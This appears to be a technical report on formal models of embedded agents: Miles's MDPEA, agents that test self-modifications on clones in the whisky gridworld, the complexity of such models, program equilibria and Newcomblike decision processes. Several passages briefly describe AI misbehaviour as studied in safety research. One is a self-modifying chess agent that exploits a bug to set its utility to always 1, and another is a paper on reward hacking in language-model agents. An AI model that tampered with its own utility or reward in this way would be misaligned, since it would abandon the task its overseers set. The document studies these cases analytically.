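An agent that doesn't know the game could treat the other agents as part of the environment and run Q-learning. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is valid only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The transition probabilities Tᵢ that player i faces depend on those policies, π₋ᵢ, so if the others are learning, Tᵢ changes over time even though T doesn't. The environment is then non-stationary for player i, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies.

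In the smuggling game, if the patrol always watches the northern pass, the southern route is worth 6 every night, or 60 in total. Once the patrol has learned to watch the southern pass, the same action in the same state is worth 0. The smuggler's estimate is now outdated because it is based on the patrol's old policy. When the smuggler switches to the northern pass, the patrol's estimates become outdated too, and both may keep switching indefinitely.

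Michael Littman's minimax-Q avoids this in zero-sum games by replacing the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of a matrix game, as in Shapley's operator. It estimates what the agent can guarantee against any opponent, so changes in the opponent's policy don't matter as long as both players keep trying every action. It converges to the value of the game, but it doesn't learn to exploit a weak opponent. General-sum games have no comparable operator, because a one-step game may not have a single value.

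No-regret learning offers a weaker guarantee. A player has no regret if, in the long run, no fixed action would have earned more on average than the actions it took. When all players of a normal-form game learn this way, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that this average need not approach a Nash equilibrium, and that impossibility theorems rule out general convergence to one when each player's learning rule does not depend on the others' rewards. Farina and colleagues note that no-regret learning is also efficient in stochastic games where one player controls all the transitions, if the players can coordinate their policies throughout the game using a random seed drawn once at the start.

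Cooperative agents can reduce the problem by training together. Amato describes centralised training for decentralised execution as the most common approach. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and policy, and sometimes the hidden state, but each finished policy uses only what its own agent will see. Methods such as MADDPG and MAPPO train each agent's policy using a shared estimate of how well the group is doing. They improve the policies in small steps, so at best they can be expected to reach a local optimum, where no small change helps.

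VDN and QMIX instead build the group's estimated value from a separate score for each agent. VDN adds the scores, and QMIX combines them so that raising one agent's score never lowers the total. The estimate is therefore highest when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action. But some rewards don't fit this form. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they choose differently. Each agent's better action depends on what the other does, but QMIX has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the other does. The estimated optimum can therefore be wrong even after unlimited training.

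This game also has a poor local optimum. If both agents choose B, neither gains by switching to A alone, so agents that learn independently may stay at B. A planner who controls both would switch them to A together.

In all these models, an agent's policy affects other agents only through the actions it produces and what they observe of those actions. An opponent that reads the agent's code can respond to the policy itself, which neither MDPs nor stochastic games can express.

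## How can a decision problem with an embedded agent be written down?

Miles lets the environment read and change agents by making them an input and an output of the transition function. His Markov decision process with embedded agents (MDPEA) is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Se, Br, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state describes everything except the agents.
- A is the set of actions.
- P is the set of perceptions, the readings that a sensor can give.
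- Se is the set of sensors. A sensor is a function that takes the state, the latest rewards and the full list of agents, and returns a perception.
- Br is the set of brains. A brain takes a reward, the current perceptions and the available actions, and returns one action and a new brain for the next step.
- R takes the state and everyone's actions, and returns a reward for each agent.
- T takes the state, the list of agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents.
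- γ is the discount factor.

An agent consists of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. T may return a longer or shorter list of agents than it received, and any agent on the new list may have different parts from before. A brain includes a learning algorithm and everything the algorithm has stored, so an agent that learns gets a new brain at every step.

### One step of the simulation

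In Miles's whisky gridworld, an agent walks around a 10 × 10 grid. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and T then moves it back to its starting cell. Its brain runs Q-learning with an exploration rate ε, the probability of taking a random action instead of the one with the highest estimated value. One cell contains whisky, which sets ε to 0.9. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent stands just west of the whisky. One step then goes as follows:

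1. The agent's sensors report whisky to the east and empty space in the other three directions.
2. The brain receives these perceptions, the last reward and the list of available actions. It returns the action "go east" and a new brain, whose table of estimates includes the latest experience.
3. R returns a reward of 0, because the agent isn't at the goal.
4. T moves the agent east and, because it is now standing on the whisky, sets ε in its brain to 0.9.

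If there are several agents, they all perceive and choose at the same time, and T then updates everything together. Each agent's brain revises itself before the environment changes it, so the agent can't respond to a modification until it has taken effect.

### A closed Markov chain

The current state, agents and rewards determine the probabilities of the next ones without outside input, so the whole system is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP with no actions to choose. Miles contrasts this with an MDP whose agent is still learning, where the state alone doesn't determine what the agent will do next. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that including changes to the policy in the state restores the Markov property, "albeit much less elegantly". An MDPEA does this systematically and keeps the parts of each agent separate.

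Because the chain describes the agent too, the designer's only choice is which brain to put in the initial list of agents. The chain then runs, and the brain's value is the expected discounted reward that its agent collects. A brain that maximizes this value is ex ante optimal in the sense used earlier.

No single agent in the chain faces an MDP, because its perceptions may not reveal the state and the other agents' brains may change. Those two features alone would still fit into a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other brains. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the world as a computation in which every part follows the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life, where a cell's eight neighbours influence what happens to it. An embedded agent is a finite region of this world with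 inputs, outputs and an internal state. It faces a POMDP if its inputs make up the whole boundary through which the world can affect its internal state.

The whisky breaks this condition because it changes ε without going through a sensor. An observer who reads the agent's brain breaks the separation in the other direction, because information then leaves the agent without going through its actions.

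### Changing and reading agents

In a POMDP, an agent that picks up a camera has to move to another layer of states, whereas in an MDPEA, T returns the same agent with an extra sensor. Picking up a hammer adds actions, losing an arm removes them, and losing its memory replaces the agent's brain with one that has an empty table. T can also copy an agent by adding a second one to the list, or destroy it by leaving it out.

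Sensors can read other agents because they take the list of agents as an input. In one of Miles's examples, two predators must stand next to their prey to catch it, but some predators secretly work against the others. Each predator has a sensor that looks up how the other predators' Q-tables would rate its own situation, which can expose the traitors. An ordinary learner could eventually identify them from their behaviour, but would have to learn about every teammate separately. Miles concedes that the information doesn't help in this game, because an agent that treats all predators alike does just as well.

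He also describes a brain that copies the Q-table of any agent that has earned significantly more over the last thousand steps. In a standard multi-agent POMDP, each agent would have to learn the task itself or imitate what it sees others do.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Reading an agent matters more when the reader acts on what it finds, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a well-known dilemma in decision theory. A hitchhiker is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver looks her in the eye and judges, with 98% accuracy, whether she will pay him for gas once they reach the city. Being rescued is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying costs her 20. The driver can't make her pay once she is safe. Her rewards are:

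| | Driver abandons her | Driver takes her to the city |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | 0 | 999,980 |
| She doesn't pay | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Refusing to pay is no worse for her in either column, so she shouldn't pay if the driver's choice is fixed. But in Miles's model, the driver has a sensor that takes her brain as an input and correctly predicts whether she will pay with probability 0.98. He drives her to the city only if the sensor returns "will pay". A brain that pays has an expected reward of 0.98 × 999,980, or about 979,980, while a brain that doesn't pay gets only 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. Paying is better as long as the sensor is right more than 50.0005% of the time.

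Miles's table also gives the driver a reward of 20 when she pays, although a payment of 20 minus 10 for gas should leave him with 10. The discrepancy doesn't affect her decision, because his brain is fixed.

Miles treats the two choices as simultaneous and says that this loses no information. But in the original story, she decides whether to pay after reaching the city, when paying can only cost her 20. The dilemma is whether a rational agent would still pay then. His version leaves out this question because it compares whole brains in advance, as a designer would.

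He also considers a POMDP in which the hitchhiker can sign a contract that forces her to pay. He rejects it because the driver would then be responding to something she had already done, whereas the dilemma depends on the driver responding to what she would do later.

### Whisky, coffee and soap

The whisky task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues. Miles explains that in the original, the whisky's effect wears off each time the agent reaches the goal. He makes it permanent because real environments don't reset. Random moves cancel out on average, so after drinking, the agent's progress towards the goal along an open row falls from 0.95 cells per step to 0.1.

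Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid the whisky even in the original task. It values the whisky cell as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, and the best route from there still leads straight to the goal. The update doesn't account for how rarely the agent will manage to follow this route. SARSA, a variant that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, does learn to walk around the whisky. But when the effect is permanent, a learner discovers it too late, as with a deadly trap.

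A planner who knows T has no such difficulty. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the state includes the agent's position and the condition of the whisky, and after the agent drinks, a random action replaces its chosen one 90% of the time. A 10 × 10 grid therefore has at most 200 states, and the standard methods for MDPs solve it easily. Miles's whisky experiments are evidence about the difficulty of learning about modifications safely rather than of computing an optimal policy.

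Researchers still use the task to test learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it as a test of robustness to self-modification. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the whisky to the agent as an "item" with a reward of 5 and doesn't mention its effect, so the agent has to discover the danger itself.

Miles tested two other substances. "Java", or coffee, sets ε back to 0.05. The Q-learning agent learned to drink it and then stay away from the whisky, since the whisky had left the agent's table of estimates intact. "Soap" erases that table. When Miles added soap to the grid, the agent no longer earned much reward, because the soap also erased anything it had learned about soap.

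### Testing a modification on a copy

Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, tries each modification on a clone first:

1. The agent runs Q-learning, using only actions that don't lead to a modification, and records its average reward.
2. When it finds an action that leads to an untested modification, it creates a clone that undergoes the modification. The clone runs ordinary Q-learning and can't make further clones.
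3. The agent stands still for a fixed period, 1,000 steps in the pseudocode, and records the clone's reward.
4. It deletes the clone. If the clone's average reward was higher than its own, the agent accepts the modification too. It never tests the same modification twice.

Miles ran each agent several times in grids with one to ten randomly placed walls, for about 20,000 steps. Just-copy-it started slowly while it watched clones, but then did well and usually avoided the whisky. It also avoided the soap, because only the clone lost its memory. It accepted several helpful modifications, such as a lower exploration rate and longer "legs" that let it move two cells at a time.

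In one run the agent drank the whisky because the clone that had drunk it happened to earn more. The agent also consistently refused a camera that would have let it see several cells in every direction. A camera can't reduce the reward of an optimal policy, since the agent could ignore it. But the additional perceptions made the Q-table so large that the clone couldn't learn to use it before the test ended. The algorithm therefore measures how quickly a modified agent learns, as well as how good the modification is.

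The comparison favours just-copy-it, which gets actions for creating and deleting a clone, and extra sensors that show which neighbouring cells would modify it and how much reward its clone receives. Miles asks whether this programs in the desired behaviour, and answers that the agent knows only that a cell would modify it, not whether the effect is good, and that ordinary Q-learning with the same sensors would still walk into the whisky. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but in a grid where whisky is the only modification, an agent with these sensors could do equally well by refusing all modifications. Miles suggests that just-copy-it could work without the warning sensors if it treated every unfamiliar perception as a possible hazard.

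His second experiment includes an agent that can't be modified, which makes the comparison fairer. Agents move through a list of files and sort them while a simulated user adds, changes and deletes files. The reward for sorting a file is the number of lines corrected minus a tenth of the number of swaps, so quicksort usually earns more than bubble sort. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent quicksort, one takes away all its sorting actions, and one clears its Q-table. A sensor identifies each program by a code but doesn't reveal what the program does.

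A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did well using bubble sort. A Q-learning agent that could run programs lost its ability to sort and earned no further reward. The just-copy-it agent acquired quicksort and avoided the two harmful programs.

Testing on a clone works only if the damage stays with the clone and appears during the test. Miles points out that the algorithm would fail if a soap erased every agent's memory, or if a bomb went off after a million steps. He suggests leaving a sleeping copy that wakes if rewards fall too far, but notes that a modification could disable this safeguard too.

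### What the model leaves out

Miles describes the MDPEA as only partially embedded. Its sensors and actions are atomic, so they work instantly and can't be partly damaged. If a rock cracks a camera, T has to replace it with a different sensor, which the brain treats as completely unfamiliar. The model can represent an ultrasonic sensor that can also act on the world only as a hidden detail of T.

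Brains are also atomic. The whisky task works only because Miles restricts it to brains with an exploration rate that the whisky can change. Two brains that would choose the same actions can respond differently to the same modification. For example, soap ruins an agent that keeps its policy in a Q-table but has no effect on one with the same policy built into its program. The designer therefore has to choose an implementation as well as a policy.

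The reward comes through a channel outside the world, where no agent can tamper with it. The code that creates agents is also outside, so an agent can't assemble another one unless T specifically allows it. Miles suggests representing agents as regions of code in a virtual machine, as in the 1984 game Core War, where two programs try to take control of each other. He also wants to limit the computing resources of brains and sensors, partly because two sensors that each report the other's output have no well-defined reading.

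### Agents that modify themselves

Other formal models of self-modification allow the environment to do much less. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let the agent's own actions change it. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that names the policy the agent will use at the next step. In another version, the second part chooses the agent's next utility function, which determines how much it values each outcome. The environment can't change the agent, and what the agent observes can't depend on its self-modifications. (They cite Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for a model in which the environment can change the agent.)

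Everitt and colleagues compare three ways an agent might evaluate its future. A hedonistic agent uses whatever utility function it will have later. If a bug lets a chess program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, this agent will exploit the bug and no longer care about chess. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will stay in control, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A Q-learning agent makes a similar mistake with the whisky when it assumes that it will act optimally after drinking. A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally in the situations it reaches.

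The option to self-modify therefore adds no difficulty for a planner. Some optimal policy never uses it, so the planner can remove the modifying actions and solve the remaining problem. But this result holds only if the world doesn't respond to the modification itself. Parfit's Hitchhiker violates this condition. If a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay could rewrite her brain before the driver arrived, she would gain about 960,000 by becoming someone who would.

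The guarantee also requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but let the agent's initial choice fall short of optimal by up to ε, which here is an amount of value, not an exploration rate. A loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ times as much at the start, so the agent may adopt a policy that will lose as much as

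min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

from step t onwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches 10, the most the agent could ever lose, at step 67. The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Seen from the start, the loss is still never more than 0.01, so it matters only to someone who cares about the later steps more than the discount factor implies.

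Mistaken knowledge does less damage when the agent optimises perfectly. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss never exceeds 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues call their setting dualistic because the agent modifies itself only through special actions. They note that it may not be possible to define self-modification in a fully embedded setting, because there is no clear boundary between the agent and its environment.

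## What hardness does the embedded problem inherit, and what does it add?

Miles argues that MDPEAs must be hard to solve because they are more general than MDPs, POMDPs and stochastic games. A short search found no published complexity classification of MDPEAs or similar models. Garrido-Merchán's monograph covers every standard class of game and how hard each is to solve, but has no chapter on embedded agents. The classifications of MDPEAs below are therefore this report's own, and although they rely on standard reductions, no specialist has checked them. The results about programs that read each other's code come from the papers named.

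### Choosing from a short list of brains

The problem is easy when there is one agent, the designer has to pick its starting brain from k candidates, and finite tables specify T, R, the sensors and the brains. The state, the agent's current parts and its latest reward then make up the joint state of a finite Markov chain. Nobody chooses anything once the chain is running, so evaluating it works like evaluating a fixed policy in an MDP. Solving one set of linear equations gives the value of every joint state, including the k possible starting points, and the designer picks the best of those. This takes time polynomial in the number of joint states.

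That number grows quickly. With 100 states, 50 brains, 3 actions and 3 sensors, T can leave the agent with any of 2³ = 8 sets of actions and any of 8 sets of sensors. That makes 50 × 8 × 8 = 3,200 possible agents and 320,000 joint states. Two agents give 100 × 3,200², or about a billion joint states. If each reward is 0 or 1, tracking each agent's latest reward doubles the one-agent total and quadruples the two-agent total.

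Fifty brains are also far too few for a learner, because each thing it learns gives it a different brain. In the whisky gridworld, the agent looks in four directions and sees one of four things in each, so it has 256 possible perceptions. With five actions, its Q-table has 1,280 entries. At 32 bits per entry, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible tables.

### POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs as MDPEAs

If the designer can choose any brain, the MDPEA inherits the difficulty of the older models. An MDPEA can encode a finite-horizon POMDP by recording the hidden state, the latest observation and the step number in each state. The agent has one sensor, which returns the observation. T updates the hidden state, draws the next observation and leaves the agent's parts unchanged. A brain returns a new brain at every step, so it can remember its whole history. The available brains therefore include every policy for the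 POMDP. The MDPEA's table is only polynomially larger than the POMDP's.

Rewards could break the translation, because a brain in an MDPEA receives its reward as an input, whereas an agent in a POMDP acts on its observations alone. If the reward depended on the hidden state, it would reveal something about that state and make the problem easier. The instances in the hardness proofs avoid this by giving no reward before the last step. In the tiling problem that Bernstein and colleagues use for Dec-POMDPs, for example, both agents receive 0 at every step until they have named their tiles, so the reward comes too late to help them. Discounting shrinks this final reward by the same factor for every brain, so only the target value has to change.

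The following lower bounds carry over to the question of whether some choice of brains reaches a target value:

| Version of the MDPEA | Older problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that reacts only to its latest perception | Memoryless policies for POMDPs | NP-hard |
| One agent, any brain, short horizon | Finite-horizon POMDP | PSPACE-hard |
| One agent that sees the whole state, compact description | Succinct MDP | EXP-hard |
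| Two agents with the same reward, any brains, short horizon | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-hard |
| One agent, any brain, no limit on the horizon | Infinite-horizon POMDP | Undecidable |

If several designers each choose a brain for their own agent, the problem is to find an equilibrium. The PPAD-hardness of computing stationary equilibria in stochastic games then carries over too if the brains are memoryless.

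Choosing a single brain is already NEXP-hard if T can copy the agent, because one choice then determines what both copies do. In the tiling problem, a valid solution has both agents following the same tiling, so T can start with one agent, clone it, and give the two copies sensors for different positions. One brain then avoids every penalty exactly when a valid tiling exists. This argument doesn't apply if someone else has already fixed the second brain, since that brain is just another part of the hidden state.

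Miles is therefore right that MDPEAs are at least as hard as the older models, as long as the designer has a rich enough choice of brains. But apart from cloning, these translations don't use the fact that the agent is embedded, because the environment never reads or changes a brain.

### Sensors that test behaviour

Evaluating a given finite-state controller for a POMDP is easy, but evaluating a given brain in an MDPEA can be impossible. Miles mentions in a footnote that a sensor could take a program stored in the environment and return whether it would ever halt. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

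Sensors that test another agent's behaviour have the same problem. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can always tell from a program's code which kind it is. Suppose a gatekeeper gives an agent a reward of 1 at the first step if the agent would never attack, even if left alone forever. For any program M, we can build a brain that runs one more step of M at each tick, waits while M is running, and attacks once M has stopped. This brain chooses every action quickly, but it is peaceful only if M runs forever. Its value is therefore 1 if M runs forever and 0 otherwise, and no algorithm can compute that value for every M, even though the reward arrives at the first step.

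This example requires a brain with unlimited memory. A brain with a fixed amount of memory would eventually repeat itself, so a planner could watch it until then and know whether it ever attacks. A more serious objection is that nobody could build the gatekeeper's sensor. The undecidability comes from allowing a sensor to be any mathematical function, so it is weak evidence about real agents.

A real gatekeeper would have to use a test it can carry out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate each other. Ideally, these programs would test whether another program's output depends on its private random numbers, but this is undecidable by Rice's theorem. They check instead whether the other program accesses those numbers. This is easy to observe, but it also flags a program that reads the numbers and ignores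 them.

### An unlimited list of agents

Evaluation can be undecidable even if every part of the MDPEA is simple and computable. T can lengthen the list of agents without limit, so the list can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head reads and writes symbols as it moves along a row of cells.

Each agent stands for one cell. Its brain records the symbol in that cell, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. A machine with two symbols and five internal states needs only 2 × 6 = 12 different brains, all of which do nothing but wait. At each step, T finds the agent under the head, replaces its brain according to the machine's rules, and marks the neighbouring agent as the head's new position. If the head reaches the end of the list, T adds a blank agent. When the machine halts, the state changes from "running" to "finished",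 and the agent the designer cares about, a bystander, starts to receive a reward of 1 per step.

The bystander's value is positive exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can always tell whether it is positive. With discounted rewards, a planner can still compute the value to any accuracy by simulating enough steps, because the list grows by at most one agent per step. The situation is the same as for the optimal value of a discounted POMDP, except that here the designer has nothing left to optimise.

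Lewandowski and colleagues build this computing power into their model by making the environment a universal computer, whose state transitions can run any algorithm, including the agent's own. An environment that can host any agent can also host any other program, so it is hard to see how a fully general model of embedded agents could avoid undecidable questions about the long run.

### Why cutting off the horizon no longer works

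Planners can approximate discounted POMDPs by ignoring everything after a finite horizon, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) applies the same approach to a much broader class of environments. This approach relies on the assumption that two policies have almost the same value if they act identically up to the horizon. The assumption fails if a sensor can read the agent's code.

Suppose the hitchhiker doesn't have to pay the driver until step 1,000. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 20 at that point is worth less than 10⁻⁴⁴ at the start. A brain that will pay and a brain that won't can behave identically for 999 steps. But the driver's sensor can usually distinguish them, so if the rescue happens at the first step, their values still differ by about 960,000.

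A planner evaluating a particular brain can still ignore late rewards, but it must account for what the brain would do at those late times, because a sensor may respond to that future behavior now. Infinitely many brains behave identically up to any given horizon, and the environment may treat each of them differently.

This can make it impossible to compute even a rough approximation of the optimal value. Suppose a lock scans the text of the agent's program, including comments, which don't affect what the program does. The lock opens and gives a reward of 1 if a comment contains a solution to a given Post correspondence problem. Checking a proposed solution is quick, so every brain is easy to evaluate. But the optimal value is 1 if the problem has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, and no algorithm can decide which for every such problem. This example needs an MDPEA with only one agent, one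 state and one step. Few real environments would reward an agent for its comments, though the earliest work on programs that read each other relied on comparing their exact text.

### Sensors that read each other

Miles's sensors can read agents that contain sensors, so two sensors can each be defined to return the other's output. If the possible readings are "yes" and "no", the definition is satisfied when both return "yes" and also when both return "no", so it doesn't determine the readings. If the second sensor instead returns the opposite of the first's output, no pair of readings satisfies the definition.

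It can be hard even to tell whether an MDPEA makes sense. Suppose it has many yes-or-no sensors, each defined by a short logical rule about the outputs of the others. Two sensors that copy each other can both read "yes" or both read "no", so such pairs can represent the variables of a logical formula. Suppose another sensor returns "yes" if the formula is true and otherwise returns the opposite of its own output. The sensors then have consistent readings exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether consistent readings exist is therefore NP-complete.

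This problem doesn't arise if the sensors are given as tables, as in the finite case above. A table lists a reading for every possible list of agents, and no table can be filled in from a contradictory definition.

Miles points out that people often reason about each other circularly without creating a contradiction in the physics. For example, two people playing rock-paper-scissors can each imagine what the other is imagining. He expects that limiting the resources of brains and sensors would remove the contradictions without making the model much less powerful, because work on open-source games has shown that programs with limited resources can still prove useful facts about each other.

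### Programs that read each other's source code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the others' source code before it chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium for these games in 2004. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both submit a program that cooperates only when the other program is identical to it, they each get 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs the players could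 get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Cooper and colleagues note that this theorem restricts which programs are allowed, to avoid problems with programs that don't halt.

Comparing source code is a fragile way to cooperate, because adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect. Critch's alternative, FairBot, looks for a proof of fewer than k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both to give up and defect. Critch says that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this wrong at first. If k is large enough, the two programs cooperate:

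1. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. This conditional is itself provable for every k.
2. From this, Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives a proof that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.
3. This general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds a number of characters roughly proportional to the number of digits in k, so the result fits within the limit when k is large.

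These programs can therefore answer a circular question about each other correctly in finite time, but small changes to them can reverse the answer. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare DUPOC, which is essentially FairBot, with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. The proof is the same as for FairBot, with the two actions exchanged.

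Critch and colleagues also listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved this problem for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. DUPOC can't cooperate alone, because it cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k.

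### Do resource bounds repair the model?

Limits on resources ensure that sensors return an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Suppose the copying sensor and the contradicting sensor work by simulating each other, and a simulation returns "no" when it reaches a maximum nesting depth. With a maximum depth of three, the copying sensor returns "yes" and the contradicting sensor returns "no". With a maximum depth of four, both return "no". At any maximum depth, at least one sensor misreports the other, because no pair of answers makes both correct.

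Bounded proof search is also extremely slow. In the simplest version, which Critch and colleagues assume, a program tries every string of up to k characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of ten, there are more than 10²⁰ strings to try, and ten characters aren't enough to prove that a program that always defects will defect. Duclaux and colleagues call the search "computationally impractical" and work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Better search methods may help in practice, but in the worst case, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k characters is NP-complete if we measure running time against k, and NEXP-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in k.

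Some outcomes depend on proving that another program's search will fail, and such a proof may not fit within the limit of k characters. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof within the limit, so the program defects but can't prove within k characters that it will.

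As a result, nobody knows what happens in some games between fully specified programs that always halt. One example is DUPOC against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC, this program finds no proof and cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove within its own limit that the other program's search fails. If it can, the proof system also has a proof of about n characters that no proof of n characters leads to a contradiction. Whether such short consistency proofs exist is an open question in logic.

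Programs can also simulate each other, which is easier to implement and doesn't require programs that are easy to prove things about. In a version Cooper and colleagues describe, a program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. With two players and ε = 0.05, the process ends after 19 nested simulations on average. With three players, if each run simulates both opponents with probability 0.95, the simulations multiply, and the chance that they ever finish is about 5%.

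Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which fixes a maximum depth T. The programs then halt with probability 1 and can achieve nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all of them. The algorithm can still take a lot of computation. If three programs run it without storing results, each makes 4ᵀ calls, or about 275 billion when T is 19. Storing the results would reduce this to a few dozen different calls.

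Another option is to accept that programs will sometimes misinterpret each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other players' code. These models can give an answer about code too complicated for a proof search, but their answers lack the guarantee that protects DUPOC from exploitation.

Resource bounds make the problem for MDPEAs decidable, but it remains hard. Suppose every brain fits in m bits, the list of agents has a maximum length, and T, R and the sensors run in polynomial time. A joint state then fits in a polynomial number of bits, although there may be exponentially many joint states. Known methods can solve a system of linear equations in memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of equations, so a planner can evaluate a brain with polynomial memory. It can try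 all 2ᵐ brains in turn, reusing the same memory. Deciding whether some brain reaches a target value is therefore in PSPACE.

The problem is also PSPACE-hard, even with only one candidate brain, because the chain can perform any computation that fits in polynomial memory. Under these bounds, just evaluating a brain is as hard as finding an optimal policy for a finite-horizon POMDP. Even a one-step problem can be NP-hard, since a lock could require the program's comments to contain a solution to a logical formula. The NEXP-hardness of cooperating or cloned agents no longer applies, because it depends on exponentially long policies, which wouldn't fit in their brains.

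## Does an optimal policy exist, and can it be learned, when the environment responds to the policy itself?

In an MDPEA, the environment can respond to anything in an agent's code, even the comments, which can make a one-step problem undecidable. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a narrower model, the Newcomblike decision process (NDP), in which the environment responds to the policy only through its action probabilities.

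The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks safer and only slightly slower. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often. Its journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. An experiment that varies the action under a fixed policy can therefore give the wrong answer about which policy is best.

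### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

An NDP has the same parts as an MDP, except that the transition function T and the reward function R also take the policy π as an input. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so the division by zero in the choice between $5 and $10 doesn't arise. The simplest NDPs have one state and one step.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

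In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so two-boxing pays 5 more whatever the policy is. But the value of the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which rises from 5 for an agent that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes. The optimal policy always takes the action that pays less.

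In most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can represent those versions. They consider their own version more realistic for software, because a program can at least use pseudo-random numbers, and anyone with its source code may know the probability of each action.

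In Death in Damascus, a problem from a 1976 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the optimal policy is randomized. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and has chosen the city by predicting the agent's policy. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, Death is also there with probability p. The expected reward is then 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing to Aleppo, so the policy's value is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 for both deterministic policies and reaches its maximum of 5 only when p = 1/2.

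### What no longer holds

The Bellman equation fails in Newcomb's problem. In a one-step problem, it requires the value of an optimal policy to equal the payoff of the best action. Under the optimal policy the box is always full, so two-boxing would yield 15, but the policy's value is only 10. The only policy that satisfies the equation is to always two-box, which is the worst policy.

Death in Damascus shows that an environment that responds to the policy may have no deterministic optimal policy, although every MDP has one. A planner therefore can't search only a finite list of policies, even when there are only two actions.

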